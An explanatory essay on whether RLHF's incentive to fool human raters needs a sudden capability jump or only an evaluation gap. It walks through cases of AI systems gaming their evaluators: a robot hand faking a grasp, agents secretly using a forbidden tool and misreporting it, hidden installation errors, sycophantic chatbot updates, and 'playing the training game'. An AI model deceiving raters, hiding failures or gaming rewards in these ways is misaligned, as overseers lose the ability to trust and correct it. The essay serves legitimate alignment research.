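# Does the Argument That RLHF Rewards Fooling Human Raters Need a Sudden Jump in AI Capability, or Only a Gap?

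## How feedback training works and how a rater can be fooled

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of their outputs. It suits tasks for which nobody can write a formula for success. A programmer would struggle to define a good summary or a tactful answer in code, but most people can pick the better of two attempts. Chatbot developers rely on RLHF, and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside ChatGPT's answers are one source of data for it.

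RLHF rewards approval, meaning how good an output looks to the rater, the person whose judgments train the model. True quality, meaning how good the output is, counts only as far as the rater can see it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #18* argues that RLHF therefore trains models to earn the approval of whoever gives feedback, and that AI systems can learn to deceive those people as they become more capable. Rater exploitation means gaining approval through the rater's errors, whether or not the model has anything that counts as an intention to deceive.

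The criticism that RLHF rewards fooling human raters can be read in two ways. On the first reading, the danger arrives when a model jumps from well below its raters' ability to well above it, too fast for anyone to notice that the ratings have become unreliable. This version doesn't apply if progress is gradual, because each model is then only a little better than the last, and people catch new tricks while they are still crude and repair the training before the next model arrives. On the second reading, the criticism needs only a gap, some area in which the model can produce work that looks better than it is and the rater can't tell. This version applies even if progress is gradual, because people would still need to find a repair, though they might have time to do so.

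Writers on AI use the word "takeoff" when they discuss the pace of progress. In a fast takeoff, AI goes from human level to superintelligence within minutes to days. This is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, as reported by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. In a gradual (or "slow") takeoff, capability rises continuously and in view. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, contrasts a continuous acceleration with a breakthrough inside a small group. According to Sarma and colleagues, his test for a gradual takeoff is whether the economy doubles its output over four years before it ever doubles it in one. That growth would still be extremely rapid by historical standards.

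### The training loop

In 2017, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, scaled RLHF up to modern machine learning. The team wanted to train simulated robots and systems that play Atari games without giving them a score to maximise. Paying a person to judge everything a system did would have cost too much, because reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a reward signal, takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. So the team trained a second model to predict the person's judgments. The resulting training loop has four steps.

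1. The policy, which is the model in training, produces outputs. In 2017 these were the movements of a robot or the moves in a game. For a chatbot they are answers to a prompt.
2. A rater compares two outputs and picks the better one. The 2017 raters watched clips one to two seconds long and took three to five seconds over a typical pair. They could also call a tie, or say that they could not compare the two.
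3. A reward model learns to predict these choices. It assigns a number to each output, and training adjusts the numbers until they fit the raters' record.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its outputs score higher on the reward model. Fresh outputs then go to the raters, and the loop continues.

The third step rests on a simple formula. Write R₁ and R₂ for the total reward that the model predicts for two clips. The predicted probability that the rater prefers the first clip is

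P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If two answers have equal rewards, the rater has a predicted 50% chance of choosing either one. A one-point lead raises the chance of choosing the higher-reward answer to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

Using a reward model saves raters a great deal of time. They commented on less than 1% of what the policy did. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, while the policy built up about 70 hours of experience. In some tasks human feedback worked better than the built-in reward. In the racing game Enduro, raters tended to favour any progress towards passing another car, which guided the policy better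 than the game's own score did. But almost all of the reward comes from the reward model's prediction of what a person would prefer, rather than directly from a person.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for rater mistakes in their formula by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. The predicted probability that the rater prefers a given clip therefore never rises above 95%, even when one clip is clearly better. This allowance handles random mistakes, which largely cancel out over many comparisons, but it doesn't correct for a rater who errs in the same direction every time. If raters regularly prefer clips in which the robot only seems to succeed, the reward model learns to give high scores for seeming to succeed.

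### Judges and automatic checks

Human raters now supply only part of the feedback. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists three kinds of reward in current use: human feedback, automatic checks, and rubrics. Automatic checks are used mostly in mathematics and coding, where a program can compare an answer with a known solution. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria. An AI model, here called the judge, scores a response on each criterion, and the scores add up to a single reward. For work that no program can check, *JudgmentBench* (2026) names preference comparisons and rubrics as the two dominant forms of feedback. People are still involved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview says that the company engages workers through data platforms for, among other things, "preference selection".

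The Chinese developer DeepSeek has largely replaced human raters. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company used rule-based checks and test cases for tasks that were easy to verify. For everything else, it dropped the conventional reward model and had the policy judge its own answers using rubrics. DeepSeek trained the policy's judging and answering together and needed only a small set of human annotations. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the policy predicts what a computer environment will send back to an AI agent. A judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and for some of the data a program also marks it right or wrong. The judge's score counts nine times as much as the program's. The Qwen developers kept the program to anchor the reward, because open-ended rewards are prone to reward hacking, which means raising a score by means other than doing the task well.

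So developers expect policies to exploit judges too. Changing the evaluator doesn't answer the criticism, because the same reasoning applies to any evaluator whose mistakes the policy can exploit. Checking a sum against its known answer leaves little to exploit, but larger tasks leave more. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from a course on RLHF, describes models that exploit graders and test harnesses (the software that runs the checks) instead of solving the problem.

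### The robot hand

The standard example of a fooled rater comes from OpenAI's June 2017 announcement of modern RLHF. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and the raters saw the scene from one camera angle. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the ball, so it appeared to be holding the ball when it wasn't.

If a real grasp and a false one look the same on the clip, raters will pick each about half the time. By the formula, the reward model will then give the two about the same number, so nothing in the reward favours real grasping. Closing fingers round a ball takes fine control, while moving a hand into the line of sight takes very little, so presumably trial and error produced the false grasp first, and switching to a real one would not have raised the reward.

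The raters were more intelligent than this system in every ordinary sense. It began by moving at random, had no language and no general knowledge of people or cameras, and was worse than a small child at picking up a ball. It could still fool the raters because they had no side view. Rater exploitation therefore needs behavior that looks right to the raters but is wrong, and training that pushes the policy towards that behavior. It does not need a superhuman model or a sudden jump to one.

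Poor visibility can also lead to a failure that anyone can see. In the game Q*bert, the policy never learned to beat the first level from human feedback, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that the short clips confused the raters. The hand's failure looked like success because the raters' errors consistently favoured the policy.

The example is only one anecdote, and OpenAI gave no figure for how often such things happened. The researchers also noticed the trick and added thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth, which solved this particular problem. A defender of gradual progress can fairly claim the episode as a small success for trial and repair, because a weak system found a crude trick and people who understood the task much better fixed it. The example shows how little it takes for exploitation to begin. It is much less clear whether people can keep finding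 similar fixes when the output is ten thousand lines of code that the rater does not understand.

### Three different failures

People use the robot hand to illustrate nearly everything that can go wrong with RLHF. But at least three separate things can fail, and using one example for all of them hides differences that matter to whether the argument needs a sudden jump in capability or only a gap.

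*Raters reward the wrong thing.* The reward model may predict the raters' verdicts perfectly well, but the verdicts themselves are wrong. The hand is an example, and so, for the most part, is an episode at OpenAI in April 2025. The company released a GPT-4o update that made the model validate nearly anything a user said. When one user reported feeling like both a god and a prophet, the model replied with admiration. Lambert recounts that OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this signal overpowered the main rewards in training. Users preferred the new version in comparison tests, though a few expert testers said it "felt off". OpenAI withdrew the update three days after release. Because users really did approve of the model's behavior, predicting their approval more accurately would not have helped.

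*The reward model mispredicts the raters.* The policy then reaches outputs that score well but that no rater would choose. DeepMind (2017) saw this when human feedback stopped early in training. The policy kept exploring and entered situations that nobody had rated, where the reward model overestimated the reward. In one game, the policy ended up hitting a ball back and forth indefinitely, with no attempt to win the point. Lambert's language-model examples include an output that repeats the word "Javascript" over and over. Hard training against an imperfect reward model tends to produce such results. The usual name for this is overoptimization, where the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

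*The policy ends up pursuing something other than reward.* Training reinforces whatever behaviour scored well, and quite different aims can produce the same behaviour during training. A policy might therefore learn an aim that led to high scores in training but no longer does in later use. This could still happen with perfect raters and a perfect reward model. The worry is serious and has a large literature of its own, but it is separate from the worry about fooling raters.

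A rough way to tell a rater's error from the reward model's is to show the rater the output. If the rater rejects it, the reward model was wrong and more ratings should help. The 2017 method makes this correction by repeatedly collecting ratings on new pairs, preferably those on which several versions of the reward model disagree most. If the rater approves of a bad output, more ratings from the same rater only confirm the mistake, as more comparisons through the same camera would have done with the robot hand.

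The criticism that RLHF rewards fooling raters concerns the raters' errors, but much of the measured evidence concerns the reward model's errors. People are too expensive to consult throughout a training run, so experimenters often use a large model in their place and study how smaller reward models fall short of it. These results show how well a reward model predicts the judgments it learned from. They bear on the criticism only with a further argument about those judgments, because a reward model that predicted its raters perfectly would have given the empty hand the same high marks that they did.

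## What counts as a capability gap and what counts as a jump

Whether the criticism of RLHF needs a jump or only a gap depends a good deal on what the two words mean. A gap can mean that the model is smarter than its raters, and people often describe the problem by saying that models will become so. It can also mean that raters see too little of what the policy did, or have too little time to look, and neither problem depends on whether the model is smarter. A jump can mean a leap in capability between one model and the next, the point at which a model passes human level, or a sudden change in how a model behaves.

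### Four gaps

The ability gap is the difference in general capability between the policy and its evaluator. Lang and Forré (2025) give an example in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, where a rater can have a complete attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture and still lack the competence to tell whether it is correct.

The information gap is the difference between what the policy has access to and what the rater sees. The robot hand earned reward through such a gap, even though its raters were far more capable than it was. AI agents routinely create information gaps, because they search the web, edit files and run commands, while a rater often reads only the final answer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* that exploiting such a gap takes little ability. They had three small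 open models, of 4 to 8 billion parameters, answer questions by searching, and also gave them a forbidden tool that supplied the correct answers. The reward depended on the result, not on how the model got it. Before training, the models used the forbidden tool on fewer than 1% of questions. After training, they used it on nearly all of them, and on 5% to 15% of questions they passed the answer off as the product of an ordinary search. The experimenters had made the tool readily available, so the figures don't measure how often small models find such shortcuts unaided.

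The effort gap is the difference between the time and work a proper check needs and what the rater can give. A programmer who is as able as the policy and can see the whole program faces no ability gap or information gap. With only three minutes to judge the program, the programmer will still miss bugs that an afternoon's work would have found. This gap can widen without any change in ability, because the policy can write more. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) treats expertise and human labour as separate parts of the capacity to oversee AI research. It points out that automated researchers can produce more experiments, code and decisions for people to review in a given time.

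The gap that training responds to is the evaluation gap, the difference between approval and true quality that the policy can reach on a given task. Gaps in ability, information and effort can all cause an evaluation gap, but none of them guarantees one. Suppose a policy far beyond any living mathematician writes a proof in a formal language, and a proof checker (a program that tests each step against the rules of logic) accepts it. The ability gap is enormous, but there is practically no evaluation gap on whether the theorem follows. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

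Different causes of a gap need different fixes. A second camera closes an information gap and more hours close an effort gap, but neither helps a rater who lacks the mathematics to follow a proof. Li and colleagues closed an information gap with an evaluator weaker than the policy. A 3-billion-parameter model read the full record of what an 8-billion-parameter policy had done and reported any cheating it could support with evidence, while a third model, as large as the policy, checked the reports. Training with penalties for confirmed cheating cut use of the forbidden tool to almost zero, and the policy answered 48% of the questions correctly without it, up from 33% before training.

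### When checking is easier than producing

An ability gap need not become an evaluation gap, because checking work is often easier than doing it. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633, but finding the two factors from 8,633 alone takes some searching, and factoring gets harder much faster than multiplication as the numbers grow. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains that producing an answer means searching a vast space of possibilities, while evaluating one does not. (Whether the search can always be avoided is the P versus NP question.) If checking were always easy, raters could supervise policies much more capable than themselves, and a wide ability gap would do little harm.

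Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, separate this computational advantage from two others. People find it easier to recognise a name than to recall it, and they can admire prose they could never write. The researchers tested the recognition advantage by teaching invented facts to eight open models, which consistently learned to recognise a fact as true before they could produce it. But when the researchers trained the models on a changed answer to one of these facts, the models gave the new answer when asked and still accepted the old one as correct, a habit that would make a judge easy to fool.

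*Hard2Verify* (2025) finds a similar advantage in advanced mathematics. When models checked the steps of their own solutions, the share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had got right. But the two shares would be equal for a model that approved every step, so the result shows only that the models rejected more wrong steps than correct ones.

On some tasks, the advantage of checking over producing shrinks or reverses. Producing an answer gets easier as the number of acceptable answers grows, while checking one may not. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compares this to darts, where hitting a large board is easy but defining exactly where its edge runs may be hard. In security work, the checker has to search for a hole in a program to confirm that it has none. Where no definite answer exists, the check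 is only an estimate of quality. Choosing outputs by such an estimate raises their expected quality, as *Rubric Curriculum RL* notes, but it doesn't guarantee that any one of them is correct.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most challenging evidence for anyone who hopes to rely on checking being easy. The study had 15 language models judge one another's answers to problems with known solutions. In mathematics, one judge (Qwen2.5-72B) rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The problems came from the same set, but the models made different kinds of mistakes. Weak models tend to contradict themselves, while a strong model is more likely to make one early mistake and reason from it consistently, so its wrong answer looks sound. The judges also solved the problems themselves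 and compared answers, so the difficulty of solving a problem carried over to checking it. When they wrongly rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, their own solution contained a mistake 39% of the time.

A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, so its answers that pass the check may still be right more often than a weaker model's. None of the models had trained against the judge, so they had not learned to make mistakes it would miss. But rater exploitation depends on mistakes that pass the check, and a larger share of the more able models' mistakes passed.

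### An information gap worked through

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models the information gap mathematically but leaves out the ability gap. In the model, the rater knows what is good, knows that some things are out of sight, and weighs the possibilities.

Write s for what actually happened, G(s) for its true value, and O(s) for what the rater sees of it, such as a log file. Different events can leave the same log, so the rater has a belief B(s′ | O(s)), which is the probability that s′ is what happened, given the log. The value of an event in the rater's eyes is the average over these possibilities:

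G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summed over every s′

The rater's comparisons follow the same kind of formula as in 2017, but with G_obs as the reward. The reward model therefore learns G_obs, and training selects the policy that looks best on average.

In the paper's main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for general computing on graphics processors. The rater sees only the log. A working driver earns 1 point and a working copy of CUDA earns another 10. A failed CUDA installation loses 5 points. The agent can also add a short command that discards error messages, but a failure hidden this way loses 6 points because the rater dislikes concealment. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. If the log shows only the driver installation, the agent either never tried to install CUDA or tried, failed and hid the failure.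 Suppose the rater gives each explanation a 50% chance.

A visible failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4, and the rater values it at −4. A hidden failure is worth 1 − 6 = −5, but the rater thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped after the driver, which would be worth 1. The rater therefore values the silent log at the average of 1 and −5, which is −2. Hiding the failure lowers the true value by 1 but raises the rater's estimate by 2. The averages over successes and failures together are as follows.

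| What the agent does | True value | Value in the rater's eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Installs the driver and stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

RLHF therefore selects the policy that hides errors. If the rater thinks a silent log conceals a failure with probability p, the rater values that log at 1 − 6p, which is higher than the value of an open failure until p reaches 5/6, or about 83%. Lang and colleagues also simulated the training with a synthetic rater, and the learned policy switched at the predicted threshold.

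They call this failure deceptive inflation. A policy shows it if, compared with the truly best policy, it makes the rater overestimate more on average and also looks better to the rater. In the example, the average overestimate is 1.5 points, compared with zero for honest logging. The definition doesn't require intent. Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, told podcast host Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that trial and error is enough to produce it. He said that if opening a refrigerator door convinced people that a robot had done a good job, and they rewarded it, RLHF would train the robot to open the door.

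Making the rater more suspicious can also lead RLHF to reward the wrong behaviour. If CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, it is best to install the driver and stop, which is worth 1 point, whereas trying CUDA is worth −2.5 on average. But a rater who is 90% sure that silence conceals a failure values the silent log at −4.4, so RLHF favours attempting the installation in full view. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that the policy reduces how much the rater underestimates its work but lowers the work's true value. Emmons compares it to a child who carries the broom through the living room while the parents are trying to watch television, so that they see the cleaning.

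Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures occurs whenever the policy that looks best is not actually the best, provided that the same events always look the same to the rater. For any policy, apparent value minus true value equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. Going from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises apparent value and lowers true value, so this difference grows, which means that either the average overestimate has grown or the average underestimate has shrunk.

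The results assume that the rater's choices, though noisy, follow expected value. Lang and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic, but they regard it as generous to RLHF. A more important assumption here is that the rater's beliefs stay fixed while the policy changes. A rater who knew exactly which policy was at work, and who reasoned perfectly, would on average give every policy its true value. In the CUDA example, such a rater would know that the agent always hides its errors, would read every silent log as a failure, and would value that policy at 3.0, below honest logging at 3.5. Missing information therefore distorts average ratings when the rater's beliefs don't fit the policy. Slow progress might give raters time to correct such beliefs, but they would need evidence from outside the logs.

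With some information gaps, no pattern of rater votes makes the best action earn the most reward. Suppose the best action and a mediocre one look identical to the rater, except that the best one occasionally leads to a third outcome that looks different. If the shared appearance earns more reward than the third outcome, the mediocre action earns more than the best one because it produces that appearance more reliably. If the shared appearance earns less, the policy does better by producing the third outcome directly.

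As a remedy, Lang and colleagues explore modeling the rater's beliefs, so that training attributes each verdict to what the rater thought had happened. They tested this in four simulated settings where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy every time. Modeling beliefs led to the right policy in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed on the example in the table. In that example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent discards errors, so no number of comparisons can reveal which the rater would prefer. A reward model can therefore fit the data perfectly while giving a huge bonus for succeeding with errors discarded.

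Outside toy examples, it is also hard to find out what raters believe, since nobody can write down a person's probability for every possible history of a computer system. Lang and Forré propose modelling beliefs about a limited set of features instead, such as whether the hand has grasped the ball. They show that the model of the rater need not be exact, as long as its features translate suitably into the rater's own, and they suggest building it from a large pre-trained model. Their proposal is still theoretical, and Li and colleagues object that existing methods of this kind depend on beliefs specified by hand, and that these don't carry over to open-ended work.

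### Three things called a jump

A capability jump, in the sense most relevant to pace, is a rise in capability from one model to the next that is so large that evaluators cannot adapt in between. Chan and colleagues raise the possibility that automating AI research will make the steps between models much larger than they are today. But a jump doesn't open an evaluation gap by itself. If the next model were much better at writing formal proofs, the proof checker could still check them.

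An AI can pass human level through steady progress, without a jump. It does so at different times on different tasks, and nothing in the training loop changes when it does. A policy slightly less capable than its raters can already exploit a hidden log or a short deadline, and becoming slightly more capable than them gains it nothing where a program checks the whole result. Human level matters more where raters check an answer by working it out themselves, as the judges in Zhou and colleagues' experiments did. That method fails when problems are too hard for the rater, though presumably this happens one problem at a time.

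Behaviour can change abruptly with no jump in capability, and at capabilities far below human level. The agent in the CUDA example never becomes more capable, yet RLHF switches from favouring honest logging to favouring hidden errors as soon as the rater's suspicion drops below 83%. The ability to check can also change abruptly. Zhou and colleagues found that, on easy problems, a judge's accuracy rose steadily with its own problem-solving ability up to a point, after which small improvements in ability brought large gains in accuracy. Someone who watched only the behaviour could mistake either change for a leap in capability.

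People also confuse the size of a gap with its growth. Imagine that raters miss 40% of the serious errors in legal contracts, and that this figure stays the same from one model to the next. In computer code, they miss 2% of the errors from the current model, 4% from the next and 8% from the one after. With contracts, RLHF can reward exploiting the raters' blind spot from the start, without any change in capability. But because the blind spot is stable, people can measure it by having experts audit a sample, and then correct for it. With code, there is little to exploit today, but each correction may be out of date when the next model arrives. The contract example is enough to support the claim that RLHF rewards fooling raters. The stronger claim that the problem gets worse as models improve requires a growing gap, as in the code example, but that growth can be smooth.

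### The least that the criticism needs

Not every evaluation gap rewards exploitation. If a rater marks every answer two points too high, comparisons between answers still come out right, and training on them does no harm. The errors have to favour the worse output. Li and colleagues restate the result from Lang and colleagues in a form that shows by how much. Let the error of a policy be its apparent value minus its true value. Then, whenever the policy that looks best is not truly best,

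error of the best-looking policy − error of the truly best policy ≥ true value lost

In the CUDA example, the rater overrates hiding by 1.5 points and rates honest logging accurately. Hiding is only 0.5 points worse in true value, so it gets the higher rating. If it had been 2 points worse, the same error would not have been enough to rate it above honest logging.

At minimum, the criticism requires two conditions. On some task, the rater must overrate a worse output, relative to a better one, by more than the difference in their true quality, and the policy must produce the worse output often enough for training to reinforce it. None of the three kinds of jump is necessary. An ability gap is not necessary either, since missing information or a short deadline can cause the rater's errors. The policy needs only enough ability to produce the misleading output, and how much that is depends on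 the task. Hiding an error message takes one short command, while writing a false proof that fools a mathematician takes considerable mathematical ability.

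## The argument premise by premise

Critics of RLHF usually argue that it rewards fooling raters, and also that using it to train powerful AI will end in catastrophe. The second conclusion requires six premises.

| | Premise | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training favours whatever raters approve. | Neither a gap nor a jump |
| 2 | Raters approve some outputs beyond their true quality. | An evaluation gap |
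| 3 | The policy can find those outputs. | Neither, only enough ability for the trick in question |
| 4 | Those outputs earn more than honest work. | An evaluation gap wide enough to outweigh the lost quality |
| 5 | Developers do not notice and correct this in time. | A gap that stays hidden, or too little time, for which a jump is one possible cause |
| 6 | The result is catastrophic and not merely bad. | A very capable policy, whether it became so gradually or in a jump |

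The first four premises establish that RLHF rewards fooling raters, and the last two lead from there to a prediction of catastrophe. A person can accept the first four and, without contradiction, still expect developers to cope with the problem.

### Learning the truth or learning the rater

The claim that training favours whatever raters approve has a weak version and a strong one. The weak version describes only the training loop, in which outputs that the policy tried and raters approved become more common. The strong version predicts that the finished model will keep seeking approval in situations unlike any in its training, even where approval doesn't match true quality. Forecasts of catastrophe generally depend on the strong version.

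Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote the best-known short version of the criticism in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In item 20, he argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so whatever best predicts their ratings must also predict those errors. A system that perfectly maximised the ratings would, he argues, seek the errors out. He doesn't mention speed in this item. He treats fast gains in capability as a separate problem under item 15, in a different part of the list.

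A low error rate among raters offers little protection against a model learning to fool them if the errors follow a pattern that the model can pick up. Suppose raters compare 10,000 pairs of answers and judge 9,500 correctly. If the 500 mistakes are random, no rule can predict them, so a model does best by treating them as noise and learning which answer is better. But if all 500 come from raters who prefer the more confident answer to a medical question, a model that learns only the truth matches 95% of the ratings, while one that also learns the raters' weakness for confidence can match them all.

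In 2023, researchers at OpenAI tested how far a model can surpass a weaker model that supervises it, which they called weak-to-strong generalization. They had a small language model label examples, with some mistakes, and trained a much larger model on those labels. The small model stood in for a human rater, and the large one for a policy more capable than its rater. The large model usually matched the correct answers more often than the small one did, so it had not simply copied the mistakes. It still did worse than when trained on correct labels, and its gains were especially poor at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is what a reward model does.

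*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, describes the opposite possibility, called the human simulator. A model that understands people well can answer a question either by reporting what it has worked out about the world or by working out what the rater would believe and reporting that. A human simulator does the second. The two methods give the same answer when the rater is right. When the rater is wrong, the human simulator gets the better rating, so every predictable error pushes training towards simulation.

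The OpenAI experiment probably understates how readily a model trained with RLHF would learn to predict and exploit its raters' mistakes. The large model had little practice predicting the small model's idiosyncratic mistakes, whereas a model trained on much of the internet has had a lot of practice predicting human ones. The large model also learned from a fixed set of labels, so its training could not test answers on the small model and reinforce those that fooled it, as RLHF can with human raters. The result does show that a student model need not inherit all its teacher's errors, which refutes the claim that human simulation follows automatically.

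In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue about Yudkowsky's item 20, Eli Tyre suggests that the order of learning might matter. Early in training a model doesn't understand the rating process in detail, so it may first learn simple aims such as not hurting people, and these may survive once it understands more. The difficulty Tyre sees is that the model must generalise far enough to get from "don't stab people" and "don't shoot people" to something like respect for people's bodies, or it will find some new way to injure them. But it must not generalise so far that it treats all these lessons as clues to what raters reward. The other speaker doubts that early habits would keep much influence, because general intelligence works mainly by modelling the world and searching for plans. Tyre isn't sure, and guesses that GPT-4, the leading model when they spoke, was closer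 to a pile of overlapping rules of thumb.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, argues in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) that it is brittle to bet that training will be powerful enough to produce a world-changing model and yet weak enough to favour honesty when dishonesty predictably earns more reward. The essay's *Appendices* describe evidence that would change Cotra's mind. Researchers would show that a model can recognise, say, the colour red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it will approach purple ones instead. They would need many such successes across different domains.

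This test may be too demanding. An optimist doesn't have to know exactly how training falls short of the maximum reward. Finding repeatedly that models stay honest when lying would have earned more reward would be enough. However, Cotra expected little from experiments on the models of 2022, and compared them to experiments that aliens might run on mice to find out whether approaching humans will conquer the aliens. The comparison has weakened as models have grown more capable.

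### Errors, and policies that find them

Nobody disputes that raters make mistakes, but critics have different mistakes in mind. The dialogue on item 20 starts with everyday ones. A theme park visitor may spend 95% of the day queuing, yet queues may make up only about 30% of what they remember. A policy that planned outings to get good reviews would therefore put too little weight on avoiding queues. Cotra adds that people neglect rare disasters and harms spread thinly over a large population. A model running a company's supply chain could raise the day-to-day efficiency that managers see while making the chain more vulnerable to a rare shortage. Raters can make all of these errors without an ability gap between them and the model.

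MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), which makes the case for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, relies more on a gap in ability between AI and its raters. It lists flattery and style over substance as problems RLHF already causes, and adds that the method "breaks down completely" once people aren't smart enough to understand the solutions an AI proposes. This doesn't require a sudden jump, because raters can reach that point one subject at a time.

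"Completely" is too strong, though, since proof checkers would still work. Cotra also accepts that asking a model for a proof or a physical demonstration would probably work well in mathematics and physics. It would work much less well in economics or public policy, where the evidence leaves room for interpretation. Yudkowsky responds to such exceptions by arguing that an AI plan strong enough to stop other people from building a dangerous AI must depend on facts its overseers don't know, so they cannot work out in advance everything the plan will do. That may be right about such ambitious plans, but it leaves largely open whether raters can supervise models on the many smaller tasks companies actually train them for.

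A policy can find some of these outputs without being clever, as the robot hand showed. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, uses the same example in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) and argues that RLHF selects for the places where people systematically overlook problems.

Cotra has in mind a far more capable model, one that knows it is being trained and understands its raters' psychology, much as a college student learns which political opinions get higher marks from a professor. Cotra calls its strategy "playing the training game": the model makes its behaviour look as good as possible and knowingly disregards what people intended whenever doing so gets more reward. Such a model can go straight to a trick that nobody has seen, whereas trial and error finds only tricks that the policy has already stumbled on. Rising capability therefore lets a model exploit more of the raters'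 errors, but this can happen gradually.

GPT-4 could describe how to threaten or bribe a rater but didn't do so in training. This is little evidence about how often models fool raters in subtler ways. Some people find it reassuring, but threats and bribes from a chatbot are a poor way to get good ratings, because the rater knows that the chatbot can neither hurt nor pay anyone. A plausible answer with a reference that nobody looks up gets good ratings without any penalty.

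Even if the policy can carry out a trick, the trick has to earn more reward than honest work. Cotra compares whole strategies rather than single outputs. If lying earns more on a handful of a thousand training tasks, a model that lies only on those tasks earns more overall than one that is always honest. Complete honesty can at best tie for the highest reward, and only if developers remove every such case. But working out when to lie takes effort, so honesty may still win when the rewards for lying are small. Tyre thinks this is partly why people really do care about their friends instead of constantly calculating their own advantage, and expects this protection to weaken in an AI with more computing power to spare.

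Mathematics also gives a reason not to assume that hard selection always ends badly. A reader of the dialogue describes theorems, proved with Drake Thomas, about a simple case in which approval is U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the rater's error, and the two are independent. If extremely good outputs are less rare than extremely large errors, choosing outputs with ever higher approval also brings ever higher true quality. A second reader objects that approval and quality may be unrelated outside the familiar cases, so that X is not independent of V. This objection seems correct for most of the examples in this debate. Confident answers, for instance, attract larger errors than hesitant ones. But it makes the fourth premise a quantitative claim that people can test, not a law.

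### Noticing and correcting in time

Developers have corrected rater exploitation before, as with the robot hand and the flattering GPT-4o update. The fifth premise is that such corrections will stop working soon enough to matter.

Most technical fields improve by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. Wentworth mentions two well-known reasons why this might fail for AI. In a fast takeoff, developers would have to get the first dangerous system right on the first attempt, and a model might behave well in order to deceive its developers. Wentworth considers neither to be among the most robust reasons, and a more basic one is that problems get hidden. If a software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, the programmers soon let the program fail silently, as the agent did in the CUDA example. The dashboard improves while undetected faults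 pile up and make the customers' experience worse. Wentworth thinks RLHF has the same effect on AI and calls it "uniquely terrible" because it hides the problems that developers would have to see in order to fix them.

Critics can therefore reach the fifth premise without assuming a jump. But one commenter on Wentworth's essay objects that it treats correction as either working or failing, when RLHF repairs some problems and hides others. The remaining danger is a matter of degree, and better RLHF could bring a model above the level of reliability that people need to survive.

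Suppose a new model has 100 exploitable faults, and its developers can detect 90 of them. A few rounds of correction may remove all 90 and leave a plainly better model. The other ten remain after every round, and they may grow more common because raters keep approving outputs that contain them. Whether the developers are now safe depends on what those ten faults are. More rounds won't help unless the developers also get better at detecting faults.

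So the commenter is right that hiding some problems doesn't doom the whole effort. Wentworth also replies that companies will fix the visible problems anyway because customers complain about them, so extra research on RLHF would matter only in the unlikely case that ordinary fixes are nearly enough. Wentworth puts the probability that correction fails to make very advanced AI safe close to 1. The commenter answers that nothing in the essay supports so much confidence, and that Christiano, whom it quotes at length, considers the effect far weaker. The commenter has the stronger argument here too, because the example of the executive shows that incentives can hide problems, but not how many.

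It is hard to know how much weight to give the defenders' point that gradual correction hasn't failed yet, because people know only about the failures that somebody noticed. If researchers train a model on human ratings and then measure its quality with more ratings of the same kind, they will miss every error that the raters share. They can catch such errors by measuring quality with something better than the training ratings, such as the judgments of experts with more time, or the correct answers in the weak-to-strong experiments. The defenders' best point is that such experiments let them study the problem now, on models that aren't yet dangerous. They also hope that models with mostly good habits will help people supervise the next ones.

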